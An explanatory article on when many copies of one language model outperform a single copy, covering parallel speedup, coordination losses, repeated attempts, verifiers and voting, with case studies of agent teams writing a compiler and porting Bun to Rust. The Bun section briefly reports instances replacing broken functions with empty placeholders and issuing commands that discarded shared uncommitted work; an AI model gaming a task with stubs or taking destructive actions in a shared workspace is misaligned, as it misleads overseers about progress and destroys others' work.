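# How many instances of one AI model can outperform a single instance, and what capability that shows

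## What does it mean for many copies of a model to outperform one?

An AI company trains a large language model once and can then run many copies of it at the same time. Usually the copies work separately, each serving a different customer, but a programmer can also have many of them work on one job. A hundred copies might each attempt the same mathematics problem, or one copy might plan a program while others write its parts and another checks them. Such groups often do better than one copy working alone.

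Some people describe that advantage as plain repetition, others as an ability that the group has and the model alone lacks. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) complain that "synergy" has become an umbrella term for several related but distinct ideas, so nobody can properly compare or dispute the claims. The first step in sorting out a given case is to identify what the copies do and don't share.

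### What the copies share

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use doesn't change. To produce a reply, a computer combines the weights with the *context*, which is the text the model is given, such as instructions, a question, documents or tool results, plus whatever the model has written so far. The calculation yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one.

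*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which works from an OECD definition, counts the weights as part of the model and the input prompt as outside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) defines a model as a particular set of weights and calls a running copy an *instance*, meaning the model together with particular text in its context. Two instances of one model therefore have the same weights but different text in their contexts.

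A *collective* is several instances of one model plus the rules that combine or connect their outputs. These rules are part of the *harness*, the surrounding program that prompts the instances, passes messages, runs tools and decides which answer to output. Even a single instance normally has a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an "agent" always tests the harness and model together. So when a collective scores well, the ability could belong to the weights or to the whole arrangement. The difference matters because a claim about the weights covers every use of the model, while a claim about a collective covers one arrangement and may not hold for a lone instance or for the same copies under another harness.

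### Why identical copies disagree

One might think that a thousand copies with the same weights amount to one copy. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, a framework for studying populations of small identical models, answers that the weights fix only a distribution over behaviours. Three things then pull the copies apart:

- Sampling. Two instances with the same question draw different tokens early on, follow different lines of reasoning and make different slips.
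- Context. The harness may give them different instructions, different parts of the job or different messages to read.
- History. Each instance builds up its own record of what it tried and what came back, and copies that began with the same memory drift apart over time.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) lists much the same factors: a reply depends on the weights, the context and the random draw, unless somebody intervenes inside the model. Anything an instance picks up from other instances is therefore in its context, and starting a new conversation with nothing carried over removes it. Only further training would move it into the weights.

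Copies of a model can diverge even with random sampling switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

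Different wording is a weak kind of difference, though, because a collective that pools answers needs copies that reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder measured something closer to that. They had two models reason about cases, such as whether a certain player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they sampled five separate stretches of reasoning and asked several times for a probability after each one. About half the variance in the answers to a case came from which stretch of reasoning preceded them, so an instance's early, partly random reasoning shifts its later judgement a good deal. The copies still had much in common, since answers that followed one stretch usually helped to predict answers that followed another, as one would expect from shared weights.

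Ferreira describes the same split in terms of error. Part of the error on a problem is systematic and shared by every copy, and the rest is specific to each run. He compares this to averaging readings from voltmeters of one factory model, which cancels the noise in each reading but keeps the calibration error they share. How much a group can gain by pooling answers depends on the proportions of the two kinds of error. Riedl and Rosas describe the limiting case, in which perfectly cloned or synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. This limit depends on how the parts behave rather than on whether they share weights. Riedl and Rosas allow that different roles or contexts can differentiate the parts, and a harness can give both to copies of a single model.

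### Five things "better" can mean

Suppose a collective has beaten a single instance. Several different things could have happened:

- It did more work per hour. Ten instances that each translate a tenth of a book finish much sooner than one, and no page is any better for it.
- It solved more problems at least once. Several attempts give several chances, and on this measure one success among them is enough.
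- It was more reliable on each problem, so that the one answer it finally gave was right more often.
- It completed longer tasks. A lone instance may run out of room in its context, or make an early slip that spoils everything after it.
- It solved problems that no single attempt solves.

These measures can give very different results for the same system. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all *k* do. If an agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time runs three times, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, and the chance of three successes is about 42%. The higher number matters to someone who needs one working program and can test the candidates, while the lower one matters to a company that puts the agent in front of customers, because extra copies don't make any given conversation more likely to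 go well.

When at least one instance solves a problem, the group still needs a way to pick out the correct answer. If two of three attempts are wrong, for example, a test suite, a proof checker, a vote or another model has to identify the right one. Without such a selector, the group may well return a wrong answer.

### Who reads whose output

Copies can produce a gain by three routes, which differ in how text flows between the copies. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing comparisons between multi-agent systems and single models, defines a *thread* as a sequence of calls (requests to the model) in which each call's input is only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. An instance that works alone is a thread, however long it works, but it stops being one once it receives text that another instance wrote.

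Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses this definition to distinguish three ways of using more computation on one task. *More samples* means running several independent one-call threads and combining their answers with a fixed rule such as majority voting. *More thinking* means running one long thread that keeps working from its own earlier output. *More agents* means that at least one call reads the output of another thread. A vote over several long threads combines more samples with more thinking, but the threads still don't communicate.

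The three routes to a collective gain line up with this only in part:

- On the *throughput route*, instances do separate pieces of work at the same time. PACE compares ways of tackling a single task, so plain division of labour over many tasks has no category of its own there.
- On the *selection route*, instances make independent attempts at the same task and a selector chooses among them. More samples is the simplest version.
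- On the *interaction route*, the gain exists only because instances read and use one another's outputs. It requires more agents in the PACE sense.

A single instance that thinks for longer can rival a collective, so a fair comparison has to give both a similar amount of computation. Five instances that exchange messages for three rounds make about fifteen calls. If they beat an instance that made a single call, the improvement may come from the messages or from the extra calls.

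Two cases are borderline. In the first, a harness lets instances read one another's work, but they make no use of it. PACE still classifies such a system as more agents, because the category depends on whether instances can read one another's work. Whether a message carried evidence its reader lacked is a separate question in PACE. The interaction route is stricter and requires the gain to depend on the reading. In the second case, an instance judges finished attempts. PACE also counts this as more agents, because the judge reads the output of other threads. But if the judge only picks a winner, the gain comes from selection, since a lone attempt had already produced the answer. If the judge instead writes a new answer from pieces of the attempts, that answer may appear in none of them, and interaction is the better description.

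Working systems usually combine several routes. Ferreira studies parallel, serial and consensus-seeking arrangements separately because each follows its own mathematics, but acknowledges that "realistic systems mix the archetypes". For example, a harness might have one instance split a program into ten parts and ten others write the parts simultaneously, each producing five drafts and keeping one that passes the tests. A reviewing instance then reads the assembled program and sends back corrections. Writing the parts in parallel saves time (throughput), the tests pick out good drafts (selection), and the plan and corrections work only because other instances read them (interaction). If the result beats what one instance wrote, the score alone doesn't show how much each route contributed. To find out, someone has to run the system with parts of it removed.

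### A hundred problems

A made-up example keeps the routes comparable. There are 100 problems, each with a definite right answer, and one model whose chance of success depends on the problem:

| Number of problems | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

One attempt at each problem yields 40 correct answers on average. The score of a single run varies, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 if the problems are independent, so a collective scoring 43 once would be little evidence that it outperforms a single instance. The same average can also come from different mixes of problems. A model that solved every problem with probability 0.4 would average 40, and so would one that always solved the same 40 and never the other 60. Extra attempts would help the first model a great deal but would not help the second.

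The zero in the table is an idealisation. It means that no independent attempt succeeds when the prompt, the harness and the amount of thinking are held fixed. Real tests can't quite establish that, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, this usually means that the task is broken, not that the agent is incapable. In the example, the 20 problems are sound, and the model doesn't solve them on its own.

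If 100 instances take one problem each, the collective finishes sooner but still gets 40 right on average. Repeated attempts with a selector could raise that number on the first 80 problems, though how much depends heavily on the selector, since a typical attempt gets half of those wrong. They can't help on the last 20, because none of the attempts contains a right answer. Ferreira writes that aggregation "concentrates existing competence and cannot manufacture it". Of the three routes, only interaction might solve any of the last 20, though a single instance thinking for longer might too. Interaction may also mostly do, with more compute, what repeated attempts already do for the first 80.

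## What do many copies add when they only divide up the work?

Instances that divide up the hundred problems finish sooner than one instance would, but they don't get more of them right. The speedup depends on how much of the work they can do at the same time, and computer engineers worked out the arithmetic for this decades ago.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against the view that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would have to come from connecting many of them. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were for data-management housekeeping, which seemed to require running in sequence. He thought engineers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The whole program could then run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

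Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

where *p* is the share of the work that several workers can do at the same time, *N* is the number of workers, and *S* is how many times faster they finish than one worker would.

If one copy of a model would take 100 hours to do a job, and 95% of the work can be split evenly among copies while the rest must be done in sequence, then *N* copies need 5 + 95/*N* hours. With 16 copies, the job takes about 10.9 hours.

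| Copies | Hours if 95% divides | Speedup | Hours if 50% divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 28.75 | 3.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 4.2 | 60 |
| 16 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 53.1 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 50.05 |

Going from 16 copies to 100 saves five hours, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than one. The job takes at least five hours no matter how many copies work on it. If only half the job can be divided, it takes at least 50 hours, and even 16 copies are mostly a waste.

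Those limits apply to a job of fixed size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three programs whose sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained the difference by noting that people run bigger problems on bigger machines, and the sequential part hardly grows with the problem. If the copies in the example have 100 hours, and five of those hours are sequential, sixteen copies can do 5 + 16 × 95 = 1,525 hours of one copy's work, or 15.25 times as much. Gustafson's formula is the right one for someone with a long queue of work, but Amdahl's still applies when someone wants a particular job done soon.

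### What coordination costs

Both formulas assume that splitting the job and joining the pieces takes no extra work. Group psychology has older terms for what happens when it does. Ivan Steiner, who classified group tasks in the 1960s and 1970s, called a task *divisible* if members can take separate parts and *unitary* if they can't. *Task performance*, a university teaching page on his scheme, gives packing rafts for a river trip as an example of a divisible task and lifting boats as a unitary one. A task is *additive* if the group's product is the sum of what the members contribute, as in a tug-of-war. The pure throughput route is additive. Steiner held that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus *process loss*, which is what the group loses through poor coordination or reduced effort.

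Process loss among copies can be enormous. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes an early system at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, in which agents claimed tasks through a shared file and locked the file while they did so. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for locks. With the locks gone, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which looks a bit like the slackened effort in human groups. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans, and hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week. (Cursor came to use different models for different roles, so this isn't a clean case of identical copies.)

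*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses in teams of one to five instances of the same model. Each team got twenty small programming tasks. In some sets nearly all the tasks were independent, and in others most had to wait for earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on the independent tasks and almost nothing on the sequential ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. Even on the independent tasks, the speedup was about 2.2, significantly below the law's limit. One of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed close to that limit.

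When instances chose their own tasks, the typical team was slower than a single instance, with a median speedup of 0.88, compared with 1.36 when tasks were assigned. Instances edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's changes, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started on functions whose prerequisites had not been written yet. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Assigning work in advance also causes delays, since the team waits for its slowest member and no other instance can take over that member's work. More copies also use more computation. On the mostly sequential tasks, teams with assigned work used nearly six times as many tokens as a single instance but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

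Some of the waste is duplication. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, found that 78% of the work of concurrent coding agents repeated a teammate's task. A shared log in which agents claim their work cut this to zero and more than tripled useful throughput. Sarkar both built and tested the log, so the size of the gain would benefit from an independent check.

Somebody also has to join the finished pieces. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports on a replay of 747 merges between code changes that AI agents had proposed at around the same time. The text of the two changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Code can still break after a clean merge if one change alters what a function returns while the other relies on the old behaviour. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to catch such failures.

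A more sophisticated merging step helps only modestly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares ways of combining changes made by agents that didn't know of each other's work. When the changes complemented each other, the combination succeeded 51 to 54% of the time. When they contradicted each other, it succeeded 10% of the time with simple concatenation, 14% with ordinary merging and 16% when a model reconciled the two.

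*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for all such losses by multiplying *N* in Amdahl's formula by an efficiency factor. At an efficiency of one half, 16 copies count as eight, and the 100-hour job takes 16.9 hours instead of 10.9. This is a rough guide, not a measurement, and it may be too optimistic. With a fixed efficiency, an extra copy always helps a little, but in practice the losses can grow with the team. If every copy exchanges messages with every other, going from five copies to 16 raises the number of pairs that must coordinate from 10 to 120.

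### Sixteen copies write a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a project he ran at Anthropic, in which sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

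No instance directed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a lock file to a shared folder, and if two tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Each instance then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and released the lock. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the instances could resolve them.

At first the work divided easily because there were many distinct failing tests, and each instance picked a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each instance took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile. Then they reached the Linux kernel, which Carlini describes as "one giant task". Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having sixteen of them didn't help.

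Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler whose output he could trust. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each instance could then work on a different bug in different files, although some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler. In Steiner's terms, Carlini had turned a unitary task into a divisible one. This depended on having a program that already solved the whole problem, and a team without one would have to find another way to split the work.

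Several parts of the project went beyond division of labour. Carlini had one instance merge duplicate code, another criticise the design and restructure the program, and another work on the documentation. These instances read and reworked what others had written. Instances also kept progress files and lists of failed approaches that later sessions could read. The tests rejected changes that broke existing features, which is closer to selection than to dividing up work.

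How much each part contributed is unknown, because Carlini doesn't report a run without them, or a run in which one instance attempted the whole job. The compiler seems respectable. In *22nd February 2026*, an entry on his link blog, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, the compiler engineer behind LLVM and Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But it has gaps that Carlini tried hard to close without full success, and he thinks it had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He had also tried the project with earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. So what sixteen copies could finish evidently depended a good deal on which model they were copies of.

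### Sixty-four copies translate Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. He used about 50 workflows, loops that hand out tasks to instances, with up to 64 instances running at a time. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

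Translation is a good job to divide. An instance could translate one of Bun's 1,448 Zig files from the original using a shared guide. But about two minutes into the first full run, one instance issued a command that set aside uncommitted changes in the folder they all shared, and soon another command discarded such changes. Separate folders for every instance would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and spread the 64 instances over four folders. The disk then became a bottleneck, because a single slow search could freeze reading and writing for minutes.

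Sumner's log shows about 796,000 added lines on 4 May, the first day of commits. "Absolutely none of it worked yet", he writes of the code at the end of the writing stage. Most of the remaining time went into making the pieces work together. One workflow untangled parts of the program that depended on each other, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Another grouped the errors by component and divided them among the 64 instances, a step that took about 12 hours according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Within two days of the first full test run on the project's servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, too few for each instance to have its own. Getting the last of them to pass on Linux took another day and a half, and Windows took longer.

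Sumner did some of the sequential work. He spent about three hours settling the translation guide with Claude, tried the method on three files, and then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. When instances began replacing broken functions with empty placeholders, he changed the instructions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats this kind of human judgement as the sequential share in Amdahl's law, the part of the work that extra agents can't shorten.

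In the compiler-error stage, the 64 instances divided the work only 16 ways. They formed groups of four, in which one instance wrote a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the reviewers' corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught faults that the Rust compiler had let through, such as code that released the same memory twice. Most of the instances were therefore reading what others had written, which is interaction if the reading improved the result.

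Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, but he gives no figure for a single instance. If all 64 copies had worked without a break and wasted nothing, one instance would have needed 704 days. The real figure is probably much lower, because the disk slowed the copies down and they slowed one another down.

### A job with a deadline

Suppose that somebody needs the 100-hour job from earlier done within a day. Sixteen copies finish it in 10.9 hours, and one copy needs a little over four days. "Can finish this job within a day" is then true of the sixteen and false of the one. Yet each piece of the job is within one copy's power, and so is the whole job if nobody minds waiting. (This assumes that a lone instance stays on track for 100 hours. Splitting a long task also keeps each context short, which is a separate advantage.)

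If we count the deadline as part of the task, several processors sharing the work can be more capable than one. A forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes a week to compute is useless, however accurate. *Moore's Law*, a set of lecture notes on parallel computing, describes a computation that has to run ten times faster than any single processor can manage. Waiting for a fast enough processor would take six to eight years, but ten systems sharing the work could do it today.

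But the numbers in the table make it hard to find anything new in the collective. Five copies finish in exactly 24 hours and four take 28.75. The fifth does the same kind of work as the other four, and if the customer extended the deadline to 30 hours, four copies would have the ability too. Meeting the deadline doesn't require a collective either, since a single instance with the same weights would finish in 20 hours on hardware five times as fast. Perhaps "within a day" never described the weights, even when only one copy was running.

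But deadlines aren't always so arbitrary. Sumner says a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features, and that the realistic alternative was to do nothing. A single instance that took many months would have caused the same problem, because Bun's developers would have had to either stop work or keep changing the program while the instance translated it. A single copy working slowly might never finish a job like that, even though it could translate any file in it. Whether the faster group has a capability that its members lack depends on whether a capability's description should include a time limit.

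## What does choosing among many independent attempts add?

Having every instance attempt all hundred problems can raise the number of right answers, while dividing the problems among the instances doesn't. The gain depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and how accurately the harness distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### At least one success

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts don't affect each other. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

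$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon applied the same formula to human groups, assuming that a group solves a puzzle whenever at least one member would have solved it alone.

At *p* = 0.1, ten attempts produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one success is 65%, because sometimes two or more succeed.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. In the example, single attempts succeed with probability 0.9 on 40 easy problems, 0.1 on 40 hard ones and 0 on the last 20. With a perfect selector, which always picks out a right answer if there is one, the expected results are:

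| Attempts per problem | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Last 20 solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 16.4 | 0 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 0 | 66.1 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 35.1 | 0 | 75.1 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 0 | 79.8 |

The total can't go above 80, since no attempt solves any of the last 20. Putting the model's average success rate of 0.4 into the formula would wrongly give 99 correct answers from ten attempts instead of 66, because it treats every problem as moderately hard.

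Nobody knows *p* for a real problem, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew *n* = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number *c* that were correct, and used the estimate

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct one. If one of ten samples is correct, half of the possible sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. A simpler method is to put the observed success rate, here 0.1, into the first formula, which gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and with few samples the bias can be large. If the true success rate is 0.1 and an evaluator draws ten samples, the shortcut's estimate of pass@10 averages 0.49, while the true value is 0.65.

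### From a hundred attempts to ten thousand

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems they had written by hand. Each problem came with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check what it returns. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If each attempt had a 28.8% chance of solving any given problem, 100 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so the problems must have differed greatly in difficulty. Three of the problems printed in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the formula, 100 attempts would solve the hardest of these three about 39% of the time.

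The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes a single attempt less likely to be the model's best guess, but it adds variety across 100 attempts, where near-copies of that guess would add little.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) took this much further, with up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. It measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt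 result at the time was 43%, from a system that used a mixture of stronger models.

Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models and prices are long out of date, but the same trade-off exists whenever a weaker model costs much less than a stronger one.

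Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold. Brown and colleagues describe the curves with a formula in which the logarithm of coverage follows a power of *k*, though it fits some of them badly. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt so far has failed shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Average coverage would rise this slowly and for so long if many problems had very low success rates, because each tenfold increase in samples would make another group of them likely to be solved.

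More attempts did not always help. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each one. On mathematics problems, though, the tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. The programming results are about as close as an experiment can come to the last 20 problems in the example.

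### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), published in September 2026, is a much harder test. It presents 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August. Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

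That makes for a nearly perfect selector. The checker compiles each submission separately and rejects any that proves a slightly different statement or adds an assumption. But it accepts only proofs written in Lean, which may take far more work than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite.

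In the official run, five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, and across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
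| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts mattered for only some of these problems. On problems 74 and 126 every attempt succeeded, so extra attempts added only variety. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom sort the six disproofs of problem 74 into three distinct arguments, so copies of one model can reach the same result by different arguments. Problems 548 and 571 look more like the hard problems in the example, where a single attempt will probably fail but one of several may succeed.

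The jump from two to five isn't a clean measurement of pass@k, however, because the extra attempts had larger budgets and varying setups. Astra solved Problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom don't count that solution because it cost $405. Their harness had calculated Astra's costs using another model's lower prices, so every attempt ran with nearly twice the intended budget. For that problem, a larger budget per attempt would have been enough. The agent could also delegate work to subagents, so one "attempt" may have involved several instances.

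On 56 of the remaining 63 problems, Astra made between two and five complete attempts each, 172 in all, and solved none of them. That doesn't prove the problems were beyond it, since three attempts that each have a 10% chance of success will all fail 73% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. So at least a dozen of the problems Astra failed to solve in these runs were solvable, though more attempts by Astra might not have solved them. All the runs together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

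### Selectors that accept wrong answers

Most tasks have no equivalent of the Lean checker. Suppose that 10% of attempts at a problem are right, and that the selector accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more attempts doesn't raise this percentage, because the selector still accepts right and wrong answers in the same proportion. It only makes the selector more likely to accept at least one answer.

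The harder the problem, the worse the mixture. If only 1% of attempts are right, the same selector's accepted answers are right 17% of the time, and if none are, every accepted answer is wrong. Suppose the harness draws up to *k* attempts at each of the hundred problems, returns the first one that this selector accepts, and gives no answer if it accepts none:

| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
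|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 57 |
| 3 | 50.1 | 7.7 | 42.2 |
| 10 | 61.6 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| 30 | 67.1 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 67.4 | 32.6 | 0 |

Going from 10 attempts to 30 adds five or six right answers and ten wrong ones. Even if computation is free, the best limit is eight attempts if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and one attempt if it does four times as much harm.

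Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They used the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the selector, then checked the accepted programs against much more extensive hidden tests. In one task, the model had to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. One faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

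Weaker models produced more of these false positives, which limits how much they can gain from repeated attempts. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several models that Stroebl and colleagues tested couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. They also found that the error rate among accepted programs rose with the number of attempts, because programs for easy tasks pass early and later attempts go increasingly to hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs are wrong. When a faulty program was counted as four times as harmful as a correct one was beneficial, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

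The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. The study also gives a reason to read some coverage figures cautiously, because false positives count as successes when the same tests both select an answer and grade it. The 56% that Brown and colleagues reported on SWE-bench Lite comes from this setup, and a programmer who doesn't already have the tests couldn't rely on that figure.

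A harness can also ask another instance of the model to check the answers, but the checker may share the blind spots of the instances that wrote them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a mathematical model of groups of instances, represents this by multiplying the share of errors a checker catches by one minus its dependence on the writer. The selector above catches 95% of wrong answers. With a dependence of 0.5, it would catch 47.5%, and 17% of the answers it accepted would be right, instead of 69%. The dependence of real checkers has to be measured, and Anchan and Sen say the hypothesis behind their result on verifiers is untested.

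### Choosing without a checker

Without a test or proof checker, a harness can still score each attempt and return the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-n*. The scores may come from a reward model, which is trained to rate answers, or from the probabilities that the original model gave to its own words. Chen and colleagues tried scoring by probability with an improved version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token from 100 samples raised this to 44.5%. Picking one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. Both methods chose from the same samples, so the 33-point difference between them was due entirely to how they chose.

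Another option is to let the attempts vote. The harness collects the final answers and returns the most common one, which researchers call *self-consistency*. The basic theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied juries. Suppose each of an odd number of voters answers a two-way question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. For five voters, the majority is right with probability

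$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

At *p* = 0.6, this comes to 0.683. With 101 voters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But when *p* is below 0.5, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

If an answer needs a strict majority, voting on the hundred problems doesn't raise the average. Five votes raise the chance of solving each easy problem from 90% to 99.1% and lower the chance for each hard one from 10% to 0.9%. Voting therefore helps customers with easy problems and hurts those with hard ones, but the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the expected total stays at 40. The standard deviation of the total falls from 2.7 to 0.8, and with more votes the outcome on each problem becomes almost certain.

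When a question has many possible answers, the right one needs only to be more common than any single wrong one to win a vote. In a large enough vote, a right answer that appears in 10% of attempts will win if no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, but it will lose if one tempting mistake appears in 30%.

More votes can help at first and hurt later. Suppose every question in a set has two possible answers, with *p* = 0.8 for half the questions and *p* = 0.45 for the other half. One vote gets 62.5% right and five votes get 67%, because accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly. With 101 votes the score is down to 58%, because accuracy on the harder questions has kept falling. With still more votes, the score approaches 50%. Stroebl and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of reversal in sets of mixed difficulty.

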